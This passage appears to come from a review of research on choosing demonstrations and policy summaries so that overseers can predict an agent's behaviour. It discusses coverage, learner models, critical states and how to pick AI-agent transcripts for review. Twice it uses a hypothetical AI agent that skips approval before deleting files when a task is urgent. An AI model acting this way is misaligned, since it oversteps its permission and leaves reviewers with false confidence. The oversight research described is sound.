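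The random group also saw eight demonstrations, while the exact-inference group saw only one. Even if the difference is real, it could arise because a single drive is too little for a person to learn from, however well chosen. The line experiment, in which every group saw the same number of examples, is better evidence that a machine-optimal set can do worse than a random one. The exact-inference set in the driving experiment illustrates another risk, that a program with a wrong model of the learner stops teaching too early.

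### When people see only one of two strategies

Huang and colleagues then looked at which test situations people got right. People tended to do well on a strategy if they had seen the car use it. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For example, people who had seen the car merge in front of other cars but never behind them tended to expect it to merge in front every time.

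To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the "helpful" demonstrations of each strategy in a set. The count is the number of times the set shows the strategy or, if it never does, minus the number of times it shows the opposite strategy. A set with three merges in front and none behind has a count of 3 for merging in front and −3 for merging behind, and a set with no merges has a count of 0 for both. This count correlated with people's scores at 0.83.

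Each point in that correlation is a group's average score on one test situation. Averages hide most of the variation between people, so the count would predict an individual's answers much less well. Huang and colleagues also defined the count after noticing the pattern in the same data. The correlation combines the benefit of seeing a strategy with the harm of seeing only its opposite, and they report no separate test of the harm, although it is the more surprising half of the finding.

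Random selection usually leaves these gaps. The car follows a single path in each situation, so a set needs at least six informative situations to show both strategies in all three classes. Only a third of situations are informative, so fewer than 2% of random sets of eight contain six or more. About half of these eight-situation sets contain no braking situation. A program that maximises belief in θ* can leave the same gaps, because it stops once its model of the viewer has learned the weights, even if the viewer has not seen every strategy.

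Inference about goals does not explain the harm by itself, because a viewer who had worked out the weights could predict that the car will merge behind when there is too little room in front, without having seen it do so. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly learn the policy directly, through imitation-style inference, in which they recall what the car did in similar situations and expect the same again. People might also predict the car's strategy before its exact path, in which case they would need an example of every strategy. Or they might infer a more complicated goal than the five features allow. A viewer who assumes that somebody chose the demonstrations to be representative would also conclude that the missing strategy is rare.

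How many errors a gap in the demonstrations causes depends on how often the missing behaviour occurs. In the test, each strategy was correct equally often, so a person who always predicted the same one would be wrong half the time. On a road where the car merges behind in 95 cases out of 100, someone who had only seen it merge behind would be wrong in just five. But those five may be the cases that matter to an overseer. Suppose an AI agent usually asks for approval before it deletes files but skips this step when a task is urgent. A reviewer who has seen three logs in which the agent asks may conclude that it always does and stop checking, whereas a reviewer who has seen no deletions has less reason to be so confident.

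### Adding the missing strategies

Coverage is the extent to which a teaching set includes every kind of behaviour the system can show. Huang and colleagues added it to the program's objective, which became

P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + λ · (number of strategies shown at least once).

This λ is separate from the one in the probabilistic models. It is 0 as long as another demonstration can noticeably increase the viewer's belief in θ*, so at first the program chooses demonstrations as before. When no demonstration can, λ becomes 1, and the program picks the situation for each missing strategy that is most informative according to the learner model.

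They applied this method to their best approximate model. For comparison, they also built a set with coverage but no learner model. They drew one random situation for each of eight strategies: the six in the table and two for drives in which the other car makes no difference. This gave as many demonstrations as the original random set. They recruited 63 more people for the two new sets and kept 53. The following table compares the main results. The sizes are rough estimates from the p-values and numbers of participants, using the same assumptions as before.

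| Set | Compared with | p-value | Approximate advantage in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best approximate model | exact inference | 0.025 | 0.6 |
| Best approximate model | random | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| Random with coverage | random | 0.159 | 0.4 |
| Best approximate model with coverage | random | 0.049 | 0.5 |

The set that combined the learner model with coverage did best and was the only one that significantly outperformed the random baseline. But its p-value of 0.049 is barely significant, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct it for multiple comparisons. A strict correction for just the two coverage sets tested against that baseline would require 0.025. They also reused scores from people recruited earlier, so participants were not randomly assigned to sets with or without coverage.

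For their test of coverage across all four groups, they report F(1,107) = 1.82 with p = .07, but that F value gives a p-value of about 0.18. The two numbers would agree if 1.82 were a t value misprinted as an F, but Huang's (2019) doctoral dissertation, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, repeats them unchanged. Neither p-value is significant, so the evidence that coverage helps overall is weak.

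It is also unclear how much the learner model adds once a set has coverage. Huang and colleagues consider the model useful because, with coverage, it significantly beat the baseline and random selection did not. However, the estimated advantages over the baseline are close, at 0.5 standard deviations for the model and 0.4 for random selection, and they report no direct comparison between the two groups. An organisation with no learner model might therefore get much of the benefit by showing each kind of behaviour once. This precaution takes little effort, so it is reasonable even on weak evidence.

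The precaution requires a list of the kinds of behaviour. For the car, Huang and colleagues could write one by hand, because there were only a few ways to respond to one other vehicle. Huang suggests that a program could instead group similar situations and paths automatically. Neither approach will find a behaviour that the system has never shown in a recorded case, so an organisation would be wise to tell overseers that the list may be incomplete.

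### Better models of the viewer

Huang, Held and colleagues (2019) concluded in the journal version of the study, *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives*, that their models did not fully capture how people extrapolate from examples. They proposed a stronger model, which Huang's dissertation describes in detail. It combines goal inference with a comparison to remembered examples, much as the exemplar model did for lines. For each possible path in a new situation, one part estimates how likely the path is given what the viewer has inferred about the weights. The other part looks for demonstrations of the same class and strategy, and gives the path no support if there are none. The viewer's expectation is the smaller of the two values. Under this model, a person who has never seen the car merge behind will not expect it to, even if the car's inferred goal makes this likely.

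Huang checked the models against the average confidence ratings from the earlier experiments. Goal inference alone correlated with the ratings at 0.34 to 0.40, depending on the approximate model, and comparison with examples alone correlated at 0.40. The combined versions correlated at 0.40 to 0.61, so the best of them accounts for about 37% of the variation, compared with 16% for the best version of either part alone. This supports the idea that people use both kinds of reasoning. But the idea of combining them came from the same data, and Huang did not test the combination on new participants or use it to choose demonstrations.

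The dissertation also examines what happens when viewers overlook a feature that matters to the car. In simulation, teaching became much less effective when Huang removed either acceleration or turning from the features the viewer considered. An exact viewer could even reject the correct trade-offs. For example, if the car brakes gently because its reward penalises acceleration, its path may not be the best one without that penalty. A viewer who ignores acceleration would then rule out the correct weights for the remaining features. When viewers considered an extra feature that played no part in the car's reward, they learned as well as before.

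Huang suspects that the real participants overlooked acceleration because they watched the car on video, where sudden braking is less noticeable than in a realistic driving simulator. Overseers may face a similar problem if the log they read leaves out something the system responded to, such as a warning message. They would need to see the missing information, because more demonstrations in the same format would also leave it out.

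Demonstrations can also fail to teach if the program misjudges how finely people distinguish paths. Huang simulated viewers who were more reluctant to reject candidates than the program assumed, by a factor of two in τ or λ, and they learned almost nothing from any set. Viewers who were less reluctant by the same factor learned well from all the sets built for approximate viewers with reward or physical distance. A teacher who is unsure should therefore err towards underestimating how much difference people see between two behaviours, and choose demonstrations that differ more clearly.

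All these models describe one typical viewer. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, object that people learn in different ways, so the robot should work out how each person learns while it teaches them. In their example, a robot arm reaches for one of two objects. Some viewers recognise its target best from a direct movement, and others from an exaggerated one. A robot that updated its estimate of the viewer after every movement soon taught as well as one that knew the viewer's type from the start, even when its initial assumption was wrong. But the viewers were simulated, and the robot could read their exact beliefs after each step. With people, it would have to infer those beliefs from test answers.

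The benefit of a learner model may also depend on how hard the test is. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) chose demonstrations using a model of what viewers believed about a robot's decisions. This improved people's predictions on difficult tests but worsened them on easy ones. The driving experiment cannot show whether Huang and colleagues' sets had a similar mixed effect, because it had only six test situations, which they had filtered so that the four paths did not look too similar.

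*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis by Narayan (2025), provides more recent evidence on how people reason. In it, 39 people learned how two robots move around a simple grid. One robot, for example, delivers a package, losing points for every step and for crossing mud, and gaining points at recharging stations. Narayan asked 25 of the participants to explain their predictions in writing and grouped these participants by the kind of explanation they gave most often. Fifteen mostly reasoned about rewards and penalties, as IRL assumes, and only two mostly referred to what they had seen the robot do before. The other eight mostly restated the task, described how confident or confused they were, or gave answers that fitted no category. Those who reasoned about rewards generally predicted the robot's behaviour better than the rest.

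This supports the assumption that people can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, although in *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) some people who watched a robot learning a task thought it had no goal. The evidence against imitation-style inference is weaker. The imitation group had only two people, so the comparison of scores means little, and people may copy what they remember without mentioning it in their explanations. The grid also made the costs easy to describe, because each one belonged to a visible square or a step, whereas a viewer of the car has to judge distances and speeds.

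Narayan's results also don't settle whether one-sided examples do harm. All participants saw the same demonstrations, which a program had chosen to teach every part of the reward step by step. They also took practice tests, and whenever they predicted a wrong path, they saw the right one next to their own. A viewer who wrongly expects a car always to merge in front would discover the mistake as soon as such a test included a merge behind. Participants in the driving experiment had no practice tests, so nothing corrected what they had concluded from an incomplete set of examples.

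## Summaries of an agent's behaviour: important moments, or moments matched to the viewer

In the driving experiment, a program could put the car in any situation. More often, an overseer has a long record of what a system has already done, such as weeks of driving or thousands of agent logs, and time to look at only a small part of it. A policy summary is a selection of moments meant to convey how an agent behaves in general. Some programs build the summary from the moments when the choice of action matters most. Others start from a learner model and look for the moments from which that learner could best predict the rest of the agent's behaviour.

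### Moments when a mistake would be costly

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, presented a program of the same name that runs an agent in simulation and saves short clips of important moments. It scores the importance of each state s as

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The importance of a state is the gap between the estimates for the best and worst available actions. For a driver, a choice between two streets has little importance if both reach the destination at about the same time, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay.

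In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program ran 50 games and kept five clips. Whenever it reached a state more important than the least important one in the summary, the new state replaced the old one. Each clip lasted 40 steps and ended ten steps after the important state, because a single state is hard to understand without its context.

A summary built this way can contain five versions of the same event. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important. For example, a summary of a video game might contain two narrow escapes, with importance 90 and 80, and a clip of the agent finding food, with importance 40. If a new escape scores 85, the basic program drops the food clip because it has the lowest score. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV replaces the escape that scored 80 if that is the most similar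 clip, and changes nothing if the most similar clip is the one that scored 90. The food clip stays in either case.

Amir and Amir tested both versions on Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They trained three agents for different lengths of time, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw summaries of two agents side by side, without the scores, and chose the agent they would like to play for them. They earned ten cents each time they picked the better one. Each participant made these choices with every type of summary.

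| Experiment | Comparison | Ratio of the odds of choosing the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| First (40 people) | HIGHLIGHTS against the first clips of play | 12.09 |
| First (40 people) | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 2.38 |
| Second (48 people) | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 3.06 |
| Second (48 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 5.15 |

If people chose correctly 60 times out of 100 with random clips, a ratio of 3.06 would mean about 82 correct choices and a ratio of 5.15 about 89. The diverse summaries clearly outperformed the basic ones only when people chose between the two weakest agents. The diverse summary of the weaker agent showed a ghost eating it, which participants often mentioned.

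Summaries made of the first clips of play were the worst, and they were particularly misleading when the two agents differed most in skill. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early in the game, which people mistook for bad play. An overseer who watches a new system from the start until time runs out relies on the same kind of sample.

Better summaries did not reliably make people more confident. In the second experiment, participants were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers do not know what a short summary has left out. An organisation therefore cannot rely on reviewers' confidence to tell whether they have seen the right examples.

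Choosing the better of two players is also easier than much of an overseer's work, because it does not require predicting any particular action. Even this comparison can fail, because two agents of very different ability may act alike in their most important moments (*I Don't Think So*, 2021). HIGHLIGHTS is still a common baseline. *From Actions to Words* (2025), for example, uses it in a user study of written summaries.

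### Critical states and the decision to take control

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used a similar idea to help people decide whether to use a system and when to take over from it. They call a state critical if a few actions are much better than the rest. One of their two methods for finding such states is to measure the entropy, or randomness, of the agent's choice of action and count the state as critical if the entropy is below a threshold. This works only if training has encouraged the agent to act randomly wherever the choice makes little difference. Otherwise the agent may always take the same action in a given state, and every state will look critical.

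The other definition uses Q-values. A state is critical if

maxₐ Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over all actions > t,

where t is again a threshold. HIGHLIGHTS subtracts the value of the worst action instead of the average, and this can matter. Suppose that three of four actions are worth 10 and the fourth is worth 0. The gap between best and worst is 10, but the gap between best and average is only 2.5. If one action is worth 10 and the other three are worth 0, the gap to the worst is still 10, while the gap to the average rises to 7.5. The average thus separates situations where the agent only has to avoid one bad action from situations where it has to find the only good one. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their own measure might not make sense when many actions are available, because an agent would never consider the worst of them.

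Both methods usually depend on the agent's own values, so they can miss its blind spots. If a car has not learned that red lights matter, its values for stopping and driving on will be nearly equal, and the summary will contain no red lights. Huang and colleagues hoped that people would notice such a gap and be ready to take control. They tested this with 72 people and the video game Pong. They assembled sets of critical states by hand for five of the six groups, with at most one flaw in each set. The sixth group saw no examples and learned only that the agent wins 95% of its games.

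People who saw the agent make a wrong move in a critical state trusted it much less (p < 0.0001). But people whose set left out an important kind of state rated the agent no lower than people who saw a flawless set did. They tended to take control more often when a ball was about to reach the paddle, but not significantly so (p = 0.11). With about 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it suggests that people react more readily to mistakes they can see than to situations missing from a summary.

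Amir and Amir propose combining several agents' importance scores so that one agent's blind spots do not determine the whole summary. A team could also add situations that experienced people consider dangerous, whatever values the agent assigns to them.

In their main study, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic. The worse one had less training and failed in a few simple situations that the other handled, although the two crashed about equally often overall. For each policy, the program took the most critical tenth of 10,000 recorded moments, sorted them into ten groups of similar moments, and showed the most critical one from each group. The 60 participants saw either these ten moments, random moments, or one minute of driving. Each participant saw both policies and rated how likely they would be to take control in nine new situations.

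Only the people who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Their stated trust showed a similar trend, but it was not significant. They were also less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy. This is useful if it prevents needless interventions, but risky in situations that the worse policy cannot handle. The main test pooled all seven critical situations, so it does not show whether people failed to take control when they should have.

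### Moments from which a viewer could work out the rest

A summary meant to help people predict a system should contain the moments that most improve their predictions. Which moments those are depends on how the viewers extrapolate. An important moment may not help much. Almost any car that has learned to drive brakes for a pedestrian, so seeing it do so does little to help viewers predict how it will behave when another driver wants to merge.

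Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared two assumptions about this: that viewers infer the agent's goal, as in IRL, or that they rely on imitation-style inference. The driving experiment had suggested that people do some of both. Lage and colleagues wrote a separate selection program for each kind of viewer. Both programs look for the set T of k examples that maximises

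ρ(π̂(T, M), π*),

where π* is the agent's true policy, π̂(T, M) is the policy that a viewer with learner model M would reconstruct from T, and ρ measures how similar the two are.

For the viewer who infers the agent's goal, the program treats every action as evidence about the weights in the agent's reward. If the agent goes left when it could have gone right, left must serve its goal at least as well, which gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy. Together, the agent's choices narrow the possible weights to those under which its policy is optimal. Many of the inequalities are redundant, so the program searches greedily for a few stretches of behaviour whose inequalities imply all the others. If the summary has room left, the program adds random stretches.

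For the imitating viewer, the program connects all states in a network, with stronger links between more similar ones. Known actions spread through the network, and the program predicts the action in each unseen state by averaging over the other states, weighted by similarity. This resembles the exemplar model of people sorting lines. At each step, the program adds the example that would leave the fewest wrong predictions among the remaining states.

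Lage and colleagues first tested the summaries on simulated viewers in three settings: a small Pac-Man game, a simulator of HIV treatment, and a gridworld, which is a board of coloured tiles that an agent moves across. In most cases, a viewer predicted the agent much better from a summary made for its own way of reasoning. In the gridworld, for example, a goal-inferring viewer predicted the agent correctly in about 91% of unseen states after the summary made for it, and in about 20% after the one made for an imitator. In Pac-Man, however, the goal-inferring viewer did about equally well with either summary.

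### What people did with matched and mismatched summaries

Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people on Mechanical Turk for the HIV and gridworld tasks. In the HIV task, bar charts showed six measurements from a patient's blood, and the agent chose one of four treatments (either of two drugs, both, or neither). The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements so that nobody could use medical knowledge. In the gridworld, the colour of a tile determined its reward, and people had to work out where the agent would go.

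Each person saw one of the two summaries for one task and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The summary stayed on the screen, so forgetting it cannot explain their errors. Afterwards, they described how they had made their predictions. The table shows the share of correct predictions. Guessing would give 0.25 in the HIV task and 0.20 in the gridworld.

| Task | Summary made for | Simulated imitator | Simulated goal-inferrer | People |
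|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | imitation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV treatment | goal inference | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Gridworld | imitation | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Gridworld | goal inference | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described imitation-style inference, such as looking for the patient with the most similar chart. Only one described working out what a treatment was for. Participants also did better with the summary made for imitators, getting about four of nine answers right instead of three (p < 0.001). A randomly chosen person who saw that summary would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about three quarters of the time.

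This is the best evidence in the study that matching matters, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Each group saw a single summary, and Lage and colleagues had chosen the summaries and test states so that a mismatched summary would clearly lower the simulated viewers' scores. On the nine test states, the simulated imitator's score fell from 0.67 to 0.33 with the mismatched summary. On all unseen states it fell only from 0.89 to 0.76, so people might also lose less in ordinary use. The summary for imitators also showed 12 separate patient states, while the other showed four sequences of three. Successive states of one patient are probably alike, so people who saw the sequences may have done worse because they saw less variety.

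The two gridworld summaries led to almost identical scores. Of the participants, 27% described inferring a goal (for example, that the agent was heading for blue tiles) and 15% described imitation. The rest gave explanations too vague to classify. The 20 people who described inferring a goal scored 0.66 on average, compared with 0.27 for the 11 who described imitation (p < 0.001).

Goal inference may work better in a gridworld, where an agent's route often reveals its goal. But the overall results imply that the people with vague explanations also averaged about 0.27, so the high scorers may have been those who understood the task best and could therefore both predict the agent and explain it. They also did equally well with either summary, unlike the simulated goal-inferrer, which did very badly with the wrong one. Some participants used cues that neither model contained, such as a tile's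 position on the screen, even though they had been told that the agent navigates only by colour.

The study tested random summaries only in simulations, not with people, so the human results do not show whether either program is better than choosing examples at random. They show only that one computed summary did better than the other in the HIV task and that neither had an advantage in the gridworld.

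### Finding out how a viewer reasons

A selection that works well in one domain may therefore work poorly in another. Lage and colleagues suggest that familiarity could explain the difference, because people relied more on imitation in the unfamiliar medical task. This is only a hypothesis, since the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, the gridworld summary showed the whole board, while the HIV summary showed separate charts. If familiarity does explain the difference, a new overseer may need examples similar to each kind of case they will face, and an experienced one may learn more from cases where the system has to trade one aim against another.

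An organisation can find out whether its overseers predict an agent's actions from similar past cases or from what they think it is trying to do. It can ask a few of them to predict some actions and explain their reasoning, as Lage and colleagues did. It can also choose test cases in which the two ways of reasoning lead to different answers, which would help with people who cannot describe how they decide. Suppose that reviewers have seen an AI agent ask for approval before deleting a colleague's files, and must now predict what it will do with a temporary file that it created itself. A reviewer who goes by similarity will probably expect the agent to ask again, while one who thinks it is trying to avoid harm to others may expect it to delete the file without asking.

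A summary can also take account of what viewers already believe. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), in *ToM4AI 2025*, a collection of workshop papers, include a proposal by Moumita Choudhury, Shuwa Miura and Shlomo Zilberstein to score each possible demonstration as

P(a | s, R*) / average of P(a | s, Rᵢ).

The numerator is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, given its true reward R*. The denominator averages the same probability over reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, drawn from the viewer's current belief. If the agent turns left with probability 0.9 and the viewer's belief implies only 0.3, the score is 3. If the viewer also expects 0.9, the score is 1, and the viewer learns little from the demonstration. The program plans a sequence of demonstrations with a high total score, giving later ones less weight.

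In a small gridworld with three goals, this method gave a simulated viewer a more accurate idea of the agent's reward. Choudhury and colleagues had not yet tested it on people. The method assumes that viewers infer goals and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which few participants in the HIV task seem to have done. It also requires the agent's true reward function, which for many systems nobody can write down.

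### Choosing which transcripts a reviewer reads

Overseers of language-model agents urgently need ways to select what they review. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), human reviewers spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each transcript of agents carrying out industrial tasks. At ten minutes each, 1,000 transcripts would take one person about 167 hours. Longer runs are even harder to review. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a 2026 ICML talk, describes their transcripts as too large for experts to review consistently.

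The importance formula is hard to apply to a language-model agent, which can write almost anything at each step and does not normally come with a Q-value for every possible action. The ICML talk proposes that experts first define success, milestones and criteria for review, and that programs and language models then search the transcript for key decision points. The choice of moments then depends less on the agent's own estimate of what matters, although the models that search can also miss some kinds of important moments.

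Other methods send a person the cases on which automated judges disagree. *AgentSim* (2026), which describes a platform for generating records of simulated agents, gives each step a divergence score:

DS = 1 − (number of models that chose the most popular action) / (number of models).

A reviewer sees the step if its score is above 0.4. With three models, the score is 0.33 when two agree and one differs, so a reviewer sees the step only if all three give different answers. If all three make the same mistake, the score is 0 and no reviewer sees the step.

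*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, has broader criteria. It sends a transcript to a person when the automated judges disagree or have low confidence, when something unexplained went wrong, or when the evidence allows more than one interpretation. It also sends transcripts where automatic checks establish what the agent did but not whether it was justified. The reviewer receives the disputed passage, the relevant rule, the state of the environment before and after, and the judges' verdicts. Seeing those verdicts may save time but could also sway the reviewer, which is why reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* were not shown the model's verdict.

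A reviewer also has to see why a passage matters. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that viewers of short clips sometimes could not tell which part of the behaviour they were supposed to notice. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that could help, because it turns a transcript into an account of the agent's activities, with links to the original passages. A reviewer can check, for instance, whether the agent changed what it was doing around when its earlier context was condensed to save space.

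These methods help people find cases that need a decision, but the same cases may make a poor teaching set. Transcripts that judges disagree on tend to be ambiguous, like the borderline lines that people learned badly from.

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, recommend combining a random sample with targeted signals. Random selection can miss rare problems. If 1% of transcripts contain a certain failure, a random batch of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none of them. But targeted selection finds only what somebody thought to look for. They also list grouping similar transcripts and taking some from each group, which adds variety much as HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does, although the result depends on which features define similarity. Any selection can also make a system look better than it is by leaving out failures, so it matters who makes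 the selection. Reviewers can check it against a random sample that the developer did not choose.

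## Demonstrations chosen against what the viewer expects

A reviewer who already knows that an AI agent asks before it deletes files learns nothing from one more log in which it asks. Choudhury and colleagues' score for demonstrations reflects how what the agent does differs from what the viewer expects. Other programs that use this difference grew out of a method for machine learners. That method compares the agent's choices with possible alternatives, whether or not anyone would have expected those alternatives.

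### Cutting away wrong goals

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest set of demonstrations from which an IRL learner could reproduce an agent's policy. Like the goal-inferring viewer that Lage and colleagues modelled, this learner treats each of the agent's choices as a constraint on the weights in its reward. If the agent takes action a in state s when it could have taken b, the weights w must satisfy

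w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Here μ(s, a) is the amount of each feature the agent can expect to meet if it takes a and then follows its policy.

Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a board of two rows and three columns. The middle cell of the top row is grey and the others are white. The agent's journey ends in the top left corner. An agent that starts in the top right corner could go straight through the grey cell, but it goes down, along the bottom row and up again. It passes through three white cells to avoid one grey one, so the penalty for a grey cell must be much larger than for a white one. The threshold is 2.539 times as large, rather than 3, because each step counts 10% less than the one before.

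The table compares this demonstration with one that starts in the middle of the bottom row. The agent walks around the grey cell in both. W is the cost of a white cell and G is the cost of a grey one.

| Constraint on the costs | Start in the middle of the bottom row | Start in the top right corner |
|---|---|---|
| W ≥ 0 | shown | shown |
| G ≥ W | shown | shown |
| G ≥ 2.539 W | not shown | shown |

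The third constraint makes the second redundant, and the first and third together fully describe the goals that lead to this policy, so one demonstration from the top right corner is enough. A learner who saw only the other demonstration might believe that a grey cell carries twice the penalty of a white one, and would then wrongly predict that an agent starting from the top right cuts through the grey cell.

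For larger problems, the program removes redundant constraints, then repeatedly adds the demonstration that shows the most constraints still missing, which is a greedy approach to a set-cover problem. On 20 random boards with eight features, the program selected about 17 single actions on average, and a learner trained on them chose wrongly in fewer than 1% of states. An earlier method, which estimated how much uncertainty remained, stopped teaching too early. Even its most careful version selected only about eight actions and left the learner wrong in about 19% of states.

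Brown and Niekum also built a learner that assumes a teacher picked its demonstrations. It gives a goal a lower probability if a good teacher would have chosen different demonstrations for that goal. This learner learned a simulated ball-sorting task more efficiently than a standard one. Since people may reason the same way, an organisation should tell overseers how it chose the demonstrations they see.

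### Why an informative demonstration can fail

Brown and Niekum tested their method only on machine learners. Lee, Admoni and Simmons adapted it for people in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by presenting the demonstrations in stages, but this did not lead to significant learning gains. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they suggested that this was because the method compares the agent's path with alternatives that people would never think of.

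Their main example is a robot that delivers packages. It loses 1 point for every step and 3 for crossing mud. In the first demonstration, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid some mud, which shows that crossing mud loses at least as many points as two steps. A viewer might now expect it to avoid mud wherever it can. In the second demonstration, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps, so the robot goes straight through. The viewer can conclude that crossing mud loses no more points than four steps.

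The standard method doesn't capture what the second demonstration teaches the viewer. It generates alternatives by changing one action on the robot's path and then letting the robot follow its usual policy. One such alternative avoids the mud at first and then goes through it, which no goal would explain. The viewer has a complete detour in mind, but the method doesn't generate that path. It can therefore undervalue a demonstration that would surprise people and overvalue one that only rules out paths nobody expected.

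Lee, Admoni and Simmons instead select demonstrations as follows:

1. Describe what the viewer might currently believe as a range of possible weights. At the start, the program assumes only that the viewer knows steps cost something.
2. Draw a sample of weights from that range.
3. For each possible demonstration, work out which path the robot would take under each sampled set of weights. These paths are the viewer's likely counterfactuals, meaning what a viewer with those beliefs would expect to see.
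4. Compare them with the robot's true path. Each difference gives a constraint of the same kind as in the set-cover method.
5. Show the demonstration that shrinks the range of possible weights by the largest factor, update the range, and repeat until no demonstration would shrink it further.

An example with invented numbers shows a strength and a weakness of this rule. Suppose a viewer thinks the robot's penalty for crossing mud could be anything from 0 to 10 steps, with every value equally likely. The two-step detour rules out values below 2 and leaves eight tenths of the range, so it scores 1/0.8 = 1.25. The walk through the mud rules out values above 4 and scores 1/0.4 = 2.5. A demonstration without mud rules out nothing and scores 1. The program would therefore start with the walk through the mud, which contradicts three fifths of what the viewer considered possible. A viewer who expected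 a wide detour might overreact and conclude that mud carries no penalty at all. Starting with the short detour would leave the same range after both demonstrations, but the first would contradict only a fifth of what the viewer considered possible.

### What people learned from surprising demonstrations

Lee, Admoni and Simmons tested the method online with 216 people and excluded four as outliers. They compared it with their earlier method, which uses one-action changes. They also tested whether it helps to introduce features gradually, for example first showing only how the robot weighs mud against steps, then recharging against steps, and finally all three together. Combining these two choices gave four groups of 54 people before the exclusions.

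Each participant learned about three robots, including the delivery robot, through five to seven demonstrations of each. They knew which features mattered but not how much weight each feature had. In principle, all four groups received the same information, because every set of demonstrations narrowed the possible weights to an equally small range. Participants then drew the path they expected each robot to take in six new situations.

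The researchers' first hypothesis was that they could predict how hard a test would be by measuring how many of the weights a viewer might believe in would lead to the correct path. If nearly all of them do, the test is easy, because even a viewer with a vague idea of the robot's goal will get it right. Participants drew the correct path in 86% of easy tests, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones, and all the differences were significant. Confidence also fell as difficulty rose (r = −0.36). A team could use such a measure to make sure that a test of overseers includes some hard cases.

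The second hypothesis was that demonstrations chosen against people's expectations would lead to better predictions and seem more informative. On average, they did not significantly improve either predictions (p = 0.49) or ratings (p = 0.08). They raised the share of correct paths on hard tests from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048), but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002). Participants also found that these demonstrations took more effort, and replayed them more often.

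Introducing features gradually, the subject of the third hypothesis, had no significant effect on predictions (p = 0.18), perceived informativeness or mental effort. Lee, Admoni and Simmons suspect that three features were too few for it to help. The fourth hypothesis was that combining both techniques would work best. The combination had the highest overall score, but the four groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.12), and participants who received it reported the most mental effort.

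| How the program chose demonstrations | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-action changes, all features at once | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One-action changes, features introduced gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Viewer's expectations, all features at once | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Viewer's expectations, features introduced gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |

The group results suggest the second and third findings need qualifying. The whole loss on easy tests came from people who saw surprising demonstrations with all features at once. They did significantly worse than each of the other groups, including the one that saw surprising demonstrations with features introduced gradually. Gradual introduction may matter when the demonstrations are demanding, even though it made no difference on average. This would fit the researchers' guess that the first few demonstrations were too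 far from what people expected. But the pattern appeared in a single experiment, and the benefit on hard tests is barely significant.

An overseer's overall accuracy depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. If nine out of ten cases are easy, losing seven percentage points of accuracy on those and gaining seven on the hard ones would lower overall accuracy by 5.6 points. That loss could still be acceptable if mistakes in hard cases do much more damage.

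### Testing viewers between demonstrations

The demonstrations in that study followed a fixed plan, which assumed that every viewer learned exactly what each demonstration could teach. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) added tests during the teaching to find out what each person had understood.

Their program keeps a large number of guesses about the weights a viewer has in mind, each with its own probability. After every demonstration or wrong answer, it lowers the probability of the guesses that conflict with the new evidence, and the stronger the conflict, the larger the reduction. It does not eliminate a guess after a single conflict, so when a viewer fails a test on something the program had rated as probably learned, it can still account for the mistake.

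The program teaches in short lessons, such as one on the penalty for mud. After the demonstrations, the viewer predicts the robot's path in a new situation. If the prediction is wrong, the program shows the correct path next to it, adds a simple demonstration of the missed point, and gives another test. A viewer who fails again gets more tests with feedback until they get one right.

The study had 204 participants after two exclusions, with 68 in each of three groups. The first group saw only demonstrations, the second also received tests and feedback, and the third went through the complete loop. All groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, 11 for the delivery robot and 22 for a harder task with a skateboard. The researchers measured regret, the reward the robot would lose if it took the path the participant predicted.

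| Teaching | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and feedback | 0.29 |
| Complete loop | 0.24 |

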